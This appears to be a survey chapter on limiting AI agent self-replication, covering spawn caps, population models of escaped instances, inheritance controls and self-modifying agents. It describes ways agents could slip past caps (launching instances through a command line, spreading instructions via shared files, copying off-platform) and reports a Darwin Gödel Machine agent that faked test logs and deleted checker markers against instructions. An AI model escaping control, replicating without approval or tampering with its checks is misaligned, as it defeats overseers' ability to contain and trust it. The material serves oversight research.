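*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proposes letting agents start sub-agents more freely while restricting what they may do. A tree of agents shares one risk budget, which the system reduces only when it approves an irreversible action or an ability that could lead to one, such as access to a secret. Sub-agents that work in a disposable copy of the code use computing power but none of the risk budget. This avoids refusing harmless sub-agents, and for a single task it seems better than a low cap on their number. However, it does not control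 selection. If the operator keeps the instructions of the most successful sub-agents for the next task, selection acts on those instructions even if none of the sub-agents ever used the risk budget.

### The red line against unapproved copying

The best-known rule requiring human permission for copying comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting on 10–11 March 2024, they agreed that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* applies this to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

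An earlier joint statement proposed that any system that crossed a red line be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and that governments cooperate to keep this possible, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

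The rule has remained a norm among experts, and no government appears to have made it binding. A year after the meeting, the World Economic Forum (2025) still described such red lines, including one against unauthorised self-replication, as a proposal. The rule forbids even the ability to copy without approval, but Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 of 32 models could already copy themselves when told to. Complying with it would require withdrawing models that anyone can download, though a ban on only the act of copying without permission could still be kept.

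The wording leaves two other gaps. Many agents now routinely start sub-agents, and it is unclear whether a user who leaves that setting on has explicitly approved each one. The rule also doesn't cover successors that are less capable than their parent. When Opus 4.6 broke into machines and installed the weaker model Qwen in the Palisade test, it arguably did not create a system "of similar or greater abilities", even though the copies of Qwen could go on to replicate.

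### Limits in use in 2026

Agent platforms set limits on copying, mostly to keep a task from generating endless sub-agents and costs, and they usually let sub-agents nest three levels deep. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent lets sub-agents nest three deep by default and run twenty at a time. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which describes a system for splitting up long tasks, also has a default depth of three. So does *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models that runs at most five sub-agents in parallel. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three levels including the original agent, so there are only two generations of descendants, and a thirty-minute limit on each sub-agent.

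A limit on how many agents run at once does not limit the total number that run over time. If a session runs twenty sub-agents at a time and replaces each one when it finishes after five minutes, it runs 240 in an hour. The limit also applies to each session separately, so a thousand users with one session each could have 20,000 sub-agents running at once.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing an agent's working memory, sets no fixed limit on how many levels deep agents can delegate. Instead, when one sub-agent starts another, it must declare which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. The rule is meant to stop an agent from passing its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which then does the same, so that the chain grows and no agent does any work. The paper reports no runaway delegation in its tests. The rule is sensible for preventing endless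 chains, but it relies on the agent's own declaration and doesn't limit how many sub-agents an agent can run in parallel.

According to *Evolutionary AI Control*, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework judges a model by whether it reaches defined levels of capability, and treats a model that reaches none of them as an acceptable risk. This test does not take into account how many instances are running. The company's AI Control Roadmap does consider large numbers of copies, and discusses keeping inventories of agents and shutting down instances and their sub-agents. Anthropic says it aims to keep unauthorised replication subcritical, meaning that each instance makes fewer than one further copy on average (R below 1). This is weaker than the Beijing red line, which permits no unauthorised copies. With an R of 0.9, each escaped instance would still lead to an average of ten instances in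 total, including itself.

### How caps fail

A cap does not restrain agents that the platform exempts or fails to count. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code counts forks of a session and resumed sub-agents toward its limit of twenty but does not block them, so the number running can exceed the limit. A mode called ultracode turns the limit off. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, every sub-agent has the same tools, planning ability and power to start sub-agents as its parent. For the purposes of selection it is a successor, but a count of only the copies of the model's weights would miss it. It would be safer to count every instance that can start others or pass something on to later ones.

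Blocking the official way of starting an agent may leave other ways open. At the depth limit, Claude Code withholds the tool that starts sub-agents. But Takashita found that after all the named tools for ten kinds of action were removed from a coding agent, it could still perform five of the ten through its command line. An agent with a command line might similarly start another instance by running the agent's program directly.

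Agents can also spread their traits without starting new agents. Suppose a platform is running its maximum of 1,000 agents, and one of them writes instructions into a shared file that lead another agent to adopt them and pass them on. If the number of agents following the instructions doubles every hour, all 1,000 will be following them in about ten hours, with no increase in the number of instances. The self-replicating prompts that Stenzel and colleagues observed spread between models in this way. Takashita counted six channels through which an agent could carry something past a reset of its working memory, and only one of them involved starting new agents. A cap on instances would cover that channel, but controlling the other five requires limits on what successors may inherit and change.

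Finally, agents may copy themselves outside the platform, where its caps don't apply. *Evolutionary AI Control* warns that rules about authorised copying can favour variants that reproduce by other routes. A stricter cap increases this advantage. Suppose some agents leave an average of 0.1 extra successors on outside machines. If the platform allows every agent three successors, these agents average 3.1 against 3 for the others, an advantage of about 3%. If it allows one, they average 1.1 against 1, an advantage of 10%, which was enough for a rare trait to become the majority in the earlier example. The strict cap still keeps the population far smaller, so this is not a reason to loosen it. But an operator who tightens a cap should also look harder for copies elsewhere, especially since the permitted population can keep producing them as it grows.

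## Why limits on each agent do not guarantee a limit on the population

A population can exceed a limit even when every agent in it passes its own test. *Evolutionary AI Control*, an unreviewed November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Andrew Cadotte, gives four mathematical examples of this and a way to still bound the total harm. Anyone can check the examples with a calculator. It is much less clear how closely real agents resemble them, and the preprint has no measurements of this.

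Zhu and Wang point out that if each accepted successor gets a fresh copy of its parent's rights, the weight of the parent's approvals multiplies along with its budget. Where a payment needs three approvals, one approving agent could start two successors, and the three could then give all the approvals. The ledger that Zhu and Wang propose closes this gap. But a ledger covers only the agents it records, and Cadotte's first example concerns agents that get outside the permitted system.

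### Continued supply

Suppose an operator runs H permitted instances, and U unauthorised ones exist outside the permitted system. From one generation to the next,

H(t+1) = a × H(t)

U(t+1) = b × U(t) + c × H(t)

Here a is the growth factor of the permitted population, b is the average number of successors that an unauthorised instance leaves (its R), and c is the average number of unauthorised successors per permitted instance. In this example, a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.001, and the population starts with 10,000 permitted instances and no unauthorised ones. Because b is below 1, an evaluator who followed any one unauthorised lineage would see it die out, typically after one or two instances.

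| Generation | Permitted instances | Unauthorised instances | Of these, newly escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 25,937 | 43 | 24 |
| 25 | 108,347 | 181 | 98 |
| 50 | 1,173,909 | 1,957 | 1,067 |

By generation 50 there are about 1,960 unauthorised instances, and their number is growing by 10% per generation, the same rate as the permitted population that supplies them. The ratio of unauthorised to permitted instances settles at c / (a − b), which here is 1 to 600.

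Even if the operator caught every escaped instance before it left a successor, making b zero, there would still be 1,067 unauthorised instances at generation 50. Halving c, the rate of escape, would halve that number. Holding the permitted population at 10,000 would reduce it far more, because the unauthorised population would then level off at 20. A population cap therefore also limits the unauthorised population, even though it doesn't apply to agents that have already escaped.

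The same reasoning applies to any source of new escapes. Each escape adds an average of 1 / (1 − b) instances over the life of its lineage, counting itself, which is two when b is 0.5. The total number of instances that escapes add over all time is therefore finite only if the total number of escapes is finite. If ten instances escape in the first generation, five in the second, 3.3 in the third and 10/n in the nth, the number of escapes per generation approaches zero, but their total grows without limit. That shouldn't worry an operator much, since only about 75 instances escape in the first thousand generations.

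Ecologists call this a source–sink system. A sink is a place where a population can't replace itself and persists only because migrants arrive from a source. *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* warns that a species can look widespread and abundant while much of its range consists of sinks, and that harm to the source can then make it collapse, as England's sparrowhawk population did when farmers used organochlorine pesticides. An operator wants such a collapse in a population of unauthorised agents. If the supply stopped at generation 50, the expected number of instances would halve each generation from 1,957 and be below one after eleven generations.

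MERS, a severe respiratory disease that people catch from camels, is a real example of continued supply. *Global status of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in dromedary camels* reports 2,189 confirmed human cases and 782 deaths by the end of March 2018. Camels had repeatedly passed the virus to people, but nobody had shown sustained spread between people outside hospitals.

MERS also shows how hard it is to tell supply from spread. *The global spread of Middle East respiratory syndrome* lists published estimates of R from 0.32 to 1.3, with much higher values inside hospitals. The 2,189 cases would imply about 1,490 separate introductions from animals if R were 0.32, but only about 220 if it were 0.9. The case count is also doubtful, because doctors mostly observe infections in the most severely affected people, as *MERS-CoV spillover at the camel-human interface* explains. An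 operator who learns of rogue instances only when they cause trouble would have the same difficulty, and wouldn't know whether to spend money on preventing escapes or on faster removal.

### Lineages that help each other

Two lineages can each shrink alone and grow together. In Cadotte's illustration, one lineage has credentials that the other needs to copy itself, and the other supplies computing power or storage. Each lineage's growth factor depends on x, the size of its partner:

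growth factor = 0.75 + 0.75 × x / (1 + x)

Without a partner, x is zero and the lineage shrinks by a quarter in every generation. If both lineages start at size 1, where one unit can stand for any number of instances, each grows by a factor of 1.125 in the first generation, and the factor rises towards 1.5 as they grow. Their combined size increases from 2 to 4.5 after five generations, 19.2 after ten and 127.6 after fifteen. Either lineage alone would have shrunk to about 0.013 after fifteen generations.

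The outcome depends on the starting sizes. For two equal lineages, the tipping point is a starting size of 0.5 each. After thirty generations, their combined size falls to 0.19 if both start at 0.49, but grows to 7.7 if both start at 0.51.

Outcomes are harder to judge when lineages start at unequal sizes. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0.25, their combined size falls from 1.25 to about 1.06 over seven generations, then grows to 4.1 by generation 30 and about 348,000 by generation 60. An evaluator who stopped watching after seven generations would have wrongly concluded that the population was under control. Lineages that start at 2 and 0.1 have a larger combined size at first, but they shrink to almost nothing because the smaller one is too small to sustain the larger one.

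These figures come from equations that allow fractions of an agent, so Cadotte also simulated individual agents that reproduce at random. Each lineage started with 256 agents, and he ran every scenario 32 times, for twelve generations each time. A lineage on its own ended with about eight agents on average. When both lineages were present but could not help each other, the result was about the same. When they could help each other, both grew in all 32 runs and ended with about 5,000 agents each.

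A cap on each lineage could prevent this. In the equations, if both lineages start at or below a quarter of a unit (64 agents in the simulation, where a unit is 256), each shrinks by at least 10% per generation. But the operator has to know which lineages help each other, and two groups that happen to trade credentials may belong to different customers.

Evaluators can also miss growth by counting only successors of the same type as their parent. Suppose there are two types, and each agent leaves an average of 0.75 successors of its own type and 0.5 of the other. Counting only same-type successors suggests decline, but the true R is 1.25.

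Cadotte chose how strongly lineages help each other, and at its maximum this help doubles a lineage's growth factor. The preprint does not show that real agents help each other that much. Testing agents together is still sensible if they will share a network. The test should include as many agents of each type as the operator intends to allow, because a handful of each might fall below the tipping point.

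### Alternating rules

Operators often change the rules agents run under, for example when they patch a defence or move work to another platform. The population can grow when an operator alternates between sets of rules, even if each set would suppress copying on its own.

Suppose an operator runs agents in two pools of servers. Under rule A, each agent in pool 2 starts two successors in pool 1 and then stops, while agents in pool 1 stop without successors. Rule B is the same with the pools swapped. Either rule, if kept in force, ends any population within two generations. But if the operator alternates the rules every generation, starting with A, the successors of an agent in pool 2 always arrive in the pool that can copy next. Their number doubles each generation and passes a trillion after forty generations.

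This example is extreme and fragile. If the operator starts with rule B instead, the agent in pool 2 leaves no successors and the population dies out at once. Cadotte therefore tried a less extreme version in which every agent leaves an average of at least 0.1 successors in each pool under either rule. Each rule alone then shrinks the population by about 45% per generation in the long run, but strict alternation still doubles it. Of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules, 58 produce growth if the operator keeps repeating them.

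Ecologists have found similar cases. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* shows mathematically that a population can persist even if all its habitats are sinks. It suggests migratory birds as an example, because they find too little food to breed well in one habitat and many die in the other during winter. *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist* describes mites that live on wheat and survive the harvest on a wild grass called brome. Their numbers fall on brome, but slowly enough that some are left to return when wheat is available again. The mites have a good habitat for part of the year, so their case is closer to that of an agent that waits out a clean-up on a poor machine than to that of Cadotte's two rules.

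One way to rule out this kind of growth is to give each agent a weight that depends on its pool and check that every rule reduces the total weight. If every rule does, the population declines in whatever order the rules are applied. The pair of rules that doubles the population fails this check because rule A reduces the total only if an agent in pool 2 counts for more than twice as much as one in pool 1, and rule B requires the opposite.

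*Evolutionary AI Control* compares defences this way, using the less tidy rules with more copying and a small, steady supply of new agents. The table shows how many of the 256 schedules ended with a larger population than they started with.

| Defence | Schedules with growth | Schedules with growth if agents also inherit a higher growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 224 |
| Cuts copying by 20%, checked under each rule alone | 88 | 145 |
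| Cuts copying by 72%, checked for every order of the rules | 0 | 0 |

The last defence is both much stronger and better tested, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of the better test. With the inherited increase, the weighted check passes only if the defence cuts copying by about two thirds, which is more than many operators would accept. A less demanding option is to restrict the schedule. For the less tidy pair of rules, Cadotte proves that the population may rise briefly but declines in the long run if each rule stays in force for at least two generations at a time.

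### Selection under a fixed ceiling

An operator may accept a small average rate of escape, say 11% of copying attempts in a test. Selection can push the average above this limit even if no variant becomes more prone to escape. Cadotte shows this with the two variants from the earlier comparison of unauthorised copying, one with a 1% chance of escape in a standard trial and the other with a 51% chance. The population starts with nine low-risk agents and one high-risk agent. Each low-risk agent leaves one successor per generation, while the high-risk agent and its descendants leave two each.

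| Generation | Low-risk agents | High-risk agents | Average chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 16.4% |

The population passes the test twice and then fails it, and the operator can work out in advance how long a pass will last. The average reaches 11% when high-risk agents make up 20% of the population. If their share is f, their odds are f / (1 − f), and each generation of selection multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two fitnesses. For the share to reach 20%, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. With a fitness ratio of 2, the population first fails at generation 2. With the 10% advantage from the earlier example of a spreading trait, it would first fail at generation 9, after an hour and a half if a generation lasts ten minutes.

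The average over copying attempts can cross the ceiling sooner. If agents with twice the fitness also make twice as many attempts, that average is already 10.1% at generation 0 and crosses the ceiling at generation 1. An operator should therefore weight the test by how often each variant tries to copy itself.

In a small population, chance can eliminate the risky variant before it spreads. In a fixed population of two, with one agent of each type and the risky variant twice as fit, the risky variant takes over with a probability of 80%. The simple formula assumes that the fitter variant always takes over, so it overestimates the expected number of escapes in this case. If the risky variant is less fit, the formula underestimates that number because it ignores the chance that the variant takes over by luck.

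### A bound on expected harm

Cadotte's remedy is to bound the expected total harm over a run instead of certifying each agent. He calls the total "burden", and it can be any cost that the operator chooses to count, such as hours of clean-up work. In its simplest form the bound is

expected harm ≤ B₀ + N × ε × d

Here B₀ is the harm without any escape, N is the expected number of copying opportunities, ε is the highest chance of escape at any opportunity, and d is the most harm any escape can add.

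We derive it by going through the opportunities in order. Each escape adds some harm, given the escapes before it, and these additions sum to the total harm above B₀. The expected addition at each opportunity is the chance of escape multiplied by the harm an escape would add. The escapes don't have to be independent, because expected values add even when events depend on one another. However, both the chance and the added harm must take account of everything that has happened so far.

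The bound is useful only if N is finite. Suppose that no agents join from outside and that, under any rule, the weighted population shrinks on average to at most a fraction q of its size in each generation. Then its expected sum over all generations is at most the starting size divided by 1 − q. This limit holds even when agents interact or the rule changes, provided that the population still shrinks by at least this much.

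In the example of continued supply, the permitted population grows, so there is no finite bound for an unlimited run, but there is one for the first fifty generations. Over that period, the permitted instances provide about 11.6 million opportunities for escape. One in a thousand leads to an escape, and each escape adds two instances on average. The expected total is therefore at most about 23,300, counting an unauthorised instance once for each generation in which it exists. Calculating the expected total directly from the equations gives about 21,300.

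### Two pools of coding agents

*Evolutionary AI Control* applies the bound to a service with 100 coding agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt at copying and then leaves, and the service quarantines every unauthorised copy before it can reproduce. A scheduler switches between two rules. One lets only agents in pool 1 create a permitted successor, which starts in pool 2, and the other does the reverse. An eligible agent has at most a 75% chance of succeeding, so the expected total number of attempts is at most 100 / (1 − 0.75) = 400, however the scheduler switches between the rules.

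| | Chance of escape | Quarantine work per escape | Expected work per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1% | 4 units | 0.04 units |
| Pool 2 | 5% | 1 unit | 0.05 units |
| Highest value of each, combined | 5% | 4 units | 0.20 units |

The expected work is at most 400 × 0.05 = 20 units with separate figures for each pool, and at most 400 × 0.20 = 80 units with uniform caps. The higher bound is also valid, but it describes an imaginary pool that is both leaky and laborious to clean. An operator who relied on it might hire four times as many people as necessary or refuse a safe deployment.

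The bound can include amounts that depend on earlier events. If opening a quarantine case adds one unit at the first escape, the total rises from 20 to 21. Adding this unit for every escape would be wrong.

Testing each rule separately would underestimate both the attempts and the work. With either rule held fixed, there are at most 175 expected attempts and 8.75 units of work. If all 100 agents start in pool 2 and the rules alternate so that the agents can always copy, there are 400 expected attempts and about 18.3 units of work. If the service admits just one new agent per generation, the expected number of agents stays bounded, but the total work grows for as long as the service runs.

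### What an operator could measure

Copying opportunities are the easiest part to measure. Permitted agents normally start successors through the platform, which can log every attempt, and an enforced cap limits the number in advance. The operator also knows when the rules changed and how many agents joined from outside.

The chance of escape is harder to establish because escapes should be rare. If n independent attempts produce no escape, the true chance could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a ceiling of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without an escape, and any escape that nobody notices would be wrongly counted as a contained attempt. The ceiling also has to hold for every variant. In the selection example, testing the whole population at generation 0 would correctly give an average of 6%, but the bound must be based on the risky variant's 51% or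 on a reliable forecast of how common that variant will become.

The harm from an escape is likely to be the least reliable estimate, since it depends on what agents do on machines that the operator doesn't control. Even the number of instances is sensitive to R. If R outside the platform is 0.85, each escape leads to an average of about seven instances, but if R is 0.95, the average is twenty. Few operators could distinguish these values using data from a handful of incidents. Quarantine before reproduction, as in the two-pool example, avoids this problem, but the outcome then depends on how quickly agents are removed.

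Cadotte calls checking these assumptions for large numbers of real agents "an open verification problem". For now, the method is probably most useful inside a company's own clusters, where the operator can enforce most of the assumptions. It is much less useful for agents that someone releases on purpose, because nobody controls how many opportunities they have.

### What a bound on an average leaves open

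Expected harm can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose agents make 400 copying attempts, each with a 5% chance of an escape that causes one unit of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. If the escapes are independent, the total will nearly always be between 10 and 30 units. But suppose instead that all the agents run on the same weights, and there is a 5% chance that these contain a flaw that makes every attempt lead to an escape. If no escapes happen without the flaw, the expected harm is still 20 units, but there is a 5% chance of 400 units.

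The theorem's conditions cover this case because they require the chance of escape to take account of earlier escapes. In the flawed population, the chance of another escape is 100% after the first, so the operator would have to set ε at 100% rather than 5%. An average from past tests doesn't satisfy the condition unless the operator can also rule out a shared flaw, which is difficult when thousands of instances share a model.

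The expected harm does limit the chance of severe harm. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the harm reaches a given level is at most the expected harm divided by that level. With an expected harm of 20 units, the chance of 200 or more is at most 10%, and the chance of 400 or more is at most 5%, which is the actual chance in the flawed population. The inequality gives no information to an operator who can cope with only 15 units, because 20 divided by 15 is more than 100%.

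A population can also reach high peaks even when its expected size stays low. In one of Cadotte's models, a fair coin decides in each generation which of two rules applies. The expected population settles at about a fifth of its starting size, yet the population will eventually exceed any given level, because the coin will produce a long enough run of strict alternation between the rules. A given run of ten generations can multiply the population by about thirty, and it takes about 1,400 generations on average to occur, which is less than ten days if each generation lasts ten minutes.

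Even the right probabilities for each generation are not enough to predict a population's peak. In another of Cadotte's examples, outside conditions are equally likely to double or halve a population's growth factor in each generation. The population has a 50% chance of tripling within two generations if the first generation's conditions persist, but no chance if good and bad generations alternate. An operator who records only how often good conditions occur couldn't tell the two situations apart.

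If the bad case would be intolerable, the operator needs a limit that holds in every case. The two-pool example has one, because each attempt produces at most one successor. An agent that lets an unauthorised copy escape therefore leaves no permitted successor to continue its line, so 100 founders can cause at most 100 escapes and, under the original charges, 400 units of quarantine work. That is twenty times the expected maximum, but the limit doesn't depend on any estimate of the chance of escape, and a shared flaw can't break it as long as quarantine still works.

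## Limiting what successors inherit and change

A flaw in shared weights is dangerous because every instance inherits it. An operator can keep many flaws and unwanted habits from spreading, however many copies there are, by controlling what passes from an instance to its successors.

### Channels of inheritance and their controls

| What a successor inherits | Control | How the control can fail |
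|---|---|---|
| Weights | The launcher (the program that starts instances) runs only weights with an approved signature | Someone runs altered weights on a machine without this check |
| Code and tools | A person or a separate program reviews each change before a successor runs it | The review tests only how the successor behaves now |
| Instructions | Every successor gets a fixed text that agents cannot edit | An agent leaves new instructions in its notes |
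| Memory | The launcher deletes memory at copying or passes on only what it has checked | Entries that are harmless separately are harmful together |
| Credentials | Each successor gets new keys with their own limits and expiry date | A parent leaves its own keys in a shared file |

A digital signature is a code that a developer computes from a file with a secret key. If a single number in the weights changes, the signature no longer matches. A matching signature therefore proves that the weights are the approved ones, but not that they are safe. Giving each new instance its own credentials lets the operator cut off one instance without disabling its relatives, which is impossible if a whole lineage shares a key.

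The launcher has to enforce these rules from outside the agent. *Evolutionary AI Control* warns that an inherited change can turn a rule that permits only authorised copies into one that also permits unauthorised ones. It also cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), who showed that an agent can get round limits on modifying itself by building a successor externally. For example, an agent that cannot edit its own code could write and run a new program that includes the change. The controls must therefore cover an instance's own files and everything it starts.

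Locking every channel prevents new variants, but selection among the existing ones continues and can become stronger. In the earlier example, a trait with a 10% advantage died out if one in ten of its carriers' successors lacked it. Exact copying removes that loss. It is safest when every instance starts from one tested version. An operator who runs several versions should decide how many copies of each to run, instead of leaving that to the agents.

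### Harris's model of self-designing programs

Harris models the opposite case, in which each program designs its successor and can change everything about it. The possible programs form an infinite tree, with the first program at the root and each branch leading to a possible successor with a certain probability. No path leads back to an earlier program, whereas a genetic mutation can reverse. Humans set each program's fitness by allocating computing power, but they don't set the probabilities on the branches.

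A program's long-term success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation in the long run. If one copy of the program gives rise to a lineage of size Z(t) after t generations, the exponent is

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's, but B's overtakes it in generation 14. The lineages' exponents, or long-run growth factors per generation, are 1.1 and 1.2, and the founders' own fitness doesn't affect them. The exponent is a geometric mean, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 doesn't grow in the long run, even though the ordinary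 average is 1.25.

Average fitness can fall because selection works only when there are alternatives. If every program has only one possible successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, reallocating computing power cannot prevent the decline.

Harris's remedy is a *locked copy*, which produces only copies of itself. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes a locked copy 10% of the time and all its other successors fail. Each unit of the original program produces 0.2 units of locked copies in the next generation, which grow to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 in the generations after that. The lineage exponent is 2, whereas without locked copies the lineage would have died out. Harris proves that if every program has at least some fixed chance of making a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest reachable value. Almost the whole population then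 consists of locked copies.

A weaker rule gives every program a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least that chance times the highest reachable fitness. With a chance of 10% and a highest fitness of 2, the guaranteed minimum is 0.2, which allows rapid decline.

Without the upper limit on fitness, new programs can keep outgrowing all the locked copies made so far, and a large share of their successors may be failures in every generation.

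Locking preserves whatever traits earned a program computing power, including deception. The earlier result that usefulness and deception both evolve assumes that fitness is the sum of the two and that some programs can approach the maximum of both. The outcome can be worse if usefulness and deception conflict. Suppose the best honest program scores 1.0 for usefulness, and a deceptive one scores 0.8 for usefulness plus 0.5 for deception. Fitness then converges on 1.3, and people end up with a program that is deceptive and less useful. Harris suggests that purely objective criteria would reduce the pressure toward deception.

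Even when almost all programs approach the highest fitness, a few poor ones may remain, which matters if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out communication between programs, merging of code and any adaptation to human behaviour. It is mostly useful for showing that an evaluator who approves a program for its high score has learned little about the programs it will design.

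### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that resembles Harris's model. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests changes instead of requiring proof.

The system begins with one coding agent: a language model whose weights stay fixed, and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

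The researchers wrote the selection rule, and the agents cannot edit it. An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working child agents it already has, but never reaches zero. The archive protects against bad changes in much the same way as locked copies, since a bad change cannot destroy a good ancestor. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, bad changes made later improvements harder and the final scores were lower.

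After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 19% for the original code. A successor can inherit a large gain in ability without any change to its weights.

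The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in performance, so a search that always built on the current leader could have missed it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose selection measure covers a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This measure is similar to the lineage exponent.

The DGM also produced agents that cheated. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the developers, describes an agent that faked a log of software tests it had never run and later treated the log as evidence that its changes had passed. The researchers then ran the DGM with agents scored on avoiding such fabrications. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool, and a hidden function checked whether the model had imitated those markers in plain text.

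One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It did so by removing the markers that the checking function looked for, despite instructions not to change them. Selecting on score alone would have favoured this cheating agent over another that scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when agents could see the checking functions.

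The researchers supervised all agent runs and used isolated environments with time limits and restricted web access. They discovered the missing markers because the archive recorded every change, which is a good argument for lineage records. But people still had to notice what the change did, which would be harder with thousands of changes a day. Hiding the checking function was not enough, because the agents could edit the code containing the markers it relied on. A safer test would also collect its evidence outside that code.

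Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. By contrast, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Agents that become less safe as they change

In the DGM, optimizing for better scores led to some cheating. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents can also become less safe while learning from ordinary work. They tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had stored strategies from three rounds of software tasks. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In another agent, automatic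 improvement of the workflow reduced the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new workflow looked harmless.

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with fixed weights whose agents stored experience only from harmless tasks. All seven became less safe. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

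| Model | Before storing experience | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The stored experience showed agents how to complete tasks and gave them few examples of declining one. Safety also got worse as agents retrieved more entries at a time. This makes memory hard to check when an agent is copied, because a filter that reads one entry at a time would find nothing wrong. Deleting the memory avoids the problem, but an operator who wants to keep it should test the successor with the memory loaded. Adding examples of refusals helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests.

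Conversation history can have the same effect as a memory file. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) documents a case from an online community of agents in which later participants neither corrected nor reported a dangerous proposal. The paper attributes this to accumulated conversation overriding the models' safety training, although one case cannot establish the cause.

The timing of such tests also matters. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Self-training, by contrast, eroded safety gradually.

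Slow erosion of safety is easy to miss if each successor is compared only with its parent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a 1% loss per generation, which compounds to about 40% after fifty generations. At that rate, every generation would pass a rule that allows a 2% loss from parent to successor, but a rule that allows a 5% loss from the founder would stop the lineage at generation 6. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes detecting this kind of drift automatically, with thresholds set from measurements taken during a calibration phase.

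Comparing a successor's behaviour with the founder's can still miss the loss of a backup safeguard. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents four overlapping safeguards, for example against using another person's login details. In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and an automatic gate accepted or rejected each deletion. A deletion caused almost no visible harm as long as another safeguard still worked. In one run, a gate that checked for harm accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% after the researchers switched to a weaker model.

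More testing can make an agent more likely to lose a safeguard. If the safeguard slightly reduces the agent's success at its tasks, a larger test is more likely to detect the gain from deleting it, and a gate that rewards success will then accept the deletion. At one size of this reduction, gates with 20-task tests kept all six agents protected, while gates with 40-task tests left all six unprotected.

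So and colleagues recommend freezing the safety text or testing each successor with one safeguard switched off at a time. Freezing the text does not always prevent misuse. An optimiser called GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, yet two of its three final agents misused credentials when run on a weaker model. The researchers proposed most of the deletions, so the experiments show which ones the gates let through but not how often agents would propose them. In 18 other runs, a model was free to rewrite the text and was told to make it cheaper to use. It seldom deleted a whole safeguard but often loosened the checks inside one.

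### Separating reproducing instances from working ones

In most animals, the cells that become eggs and sperm (the germ line) separate early in development from the other cells (the soma), so offspring do not inherit a mutation in a parent's liver cell, even though it may harm the parent.

An operator could similarly keep a few sealed templates that do no outside work. The launcher would start every working instance, including any sub-agents that a working instance requests, from a template. It would delete each instance's memory when that instance stops. Working instances could still learn during a task, but they couldn't pass anything on.

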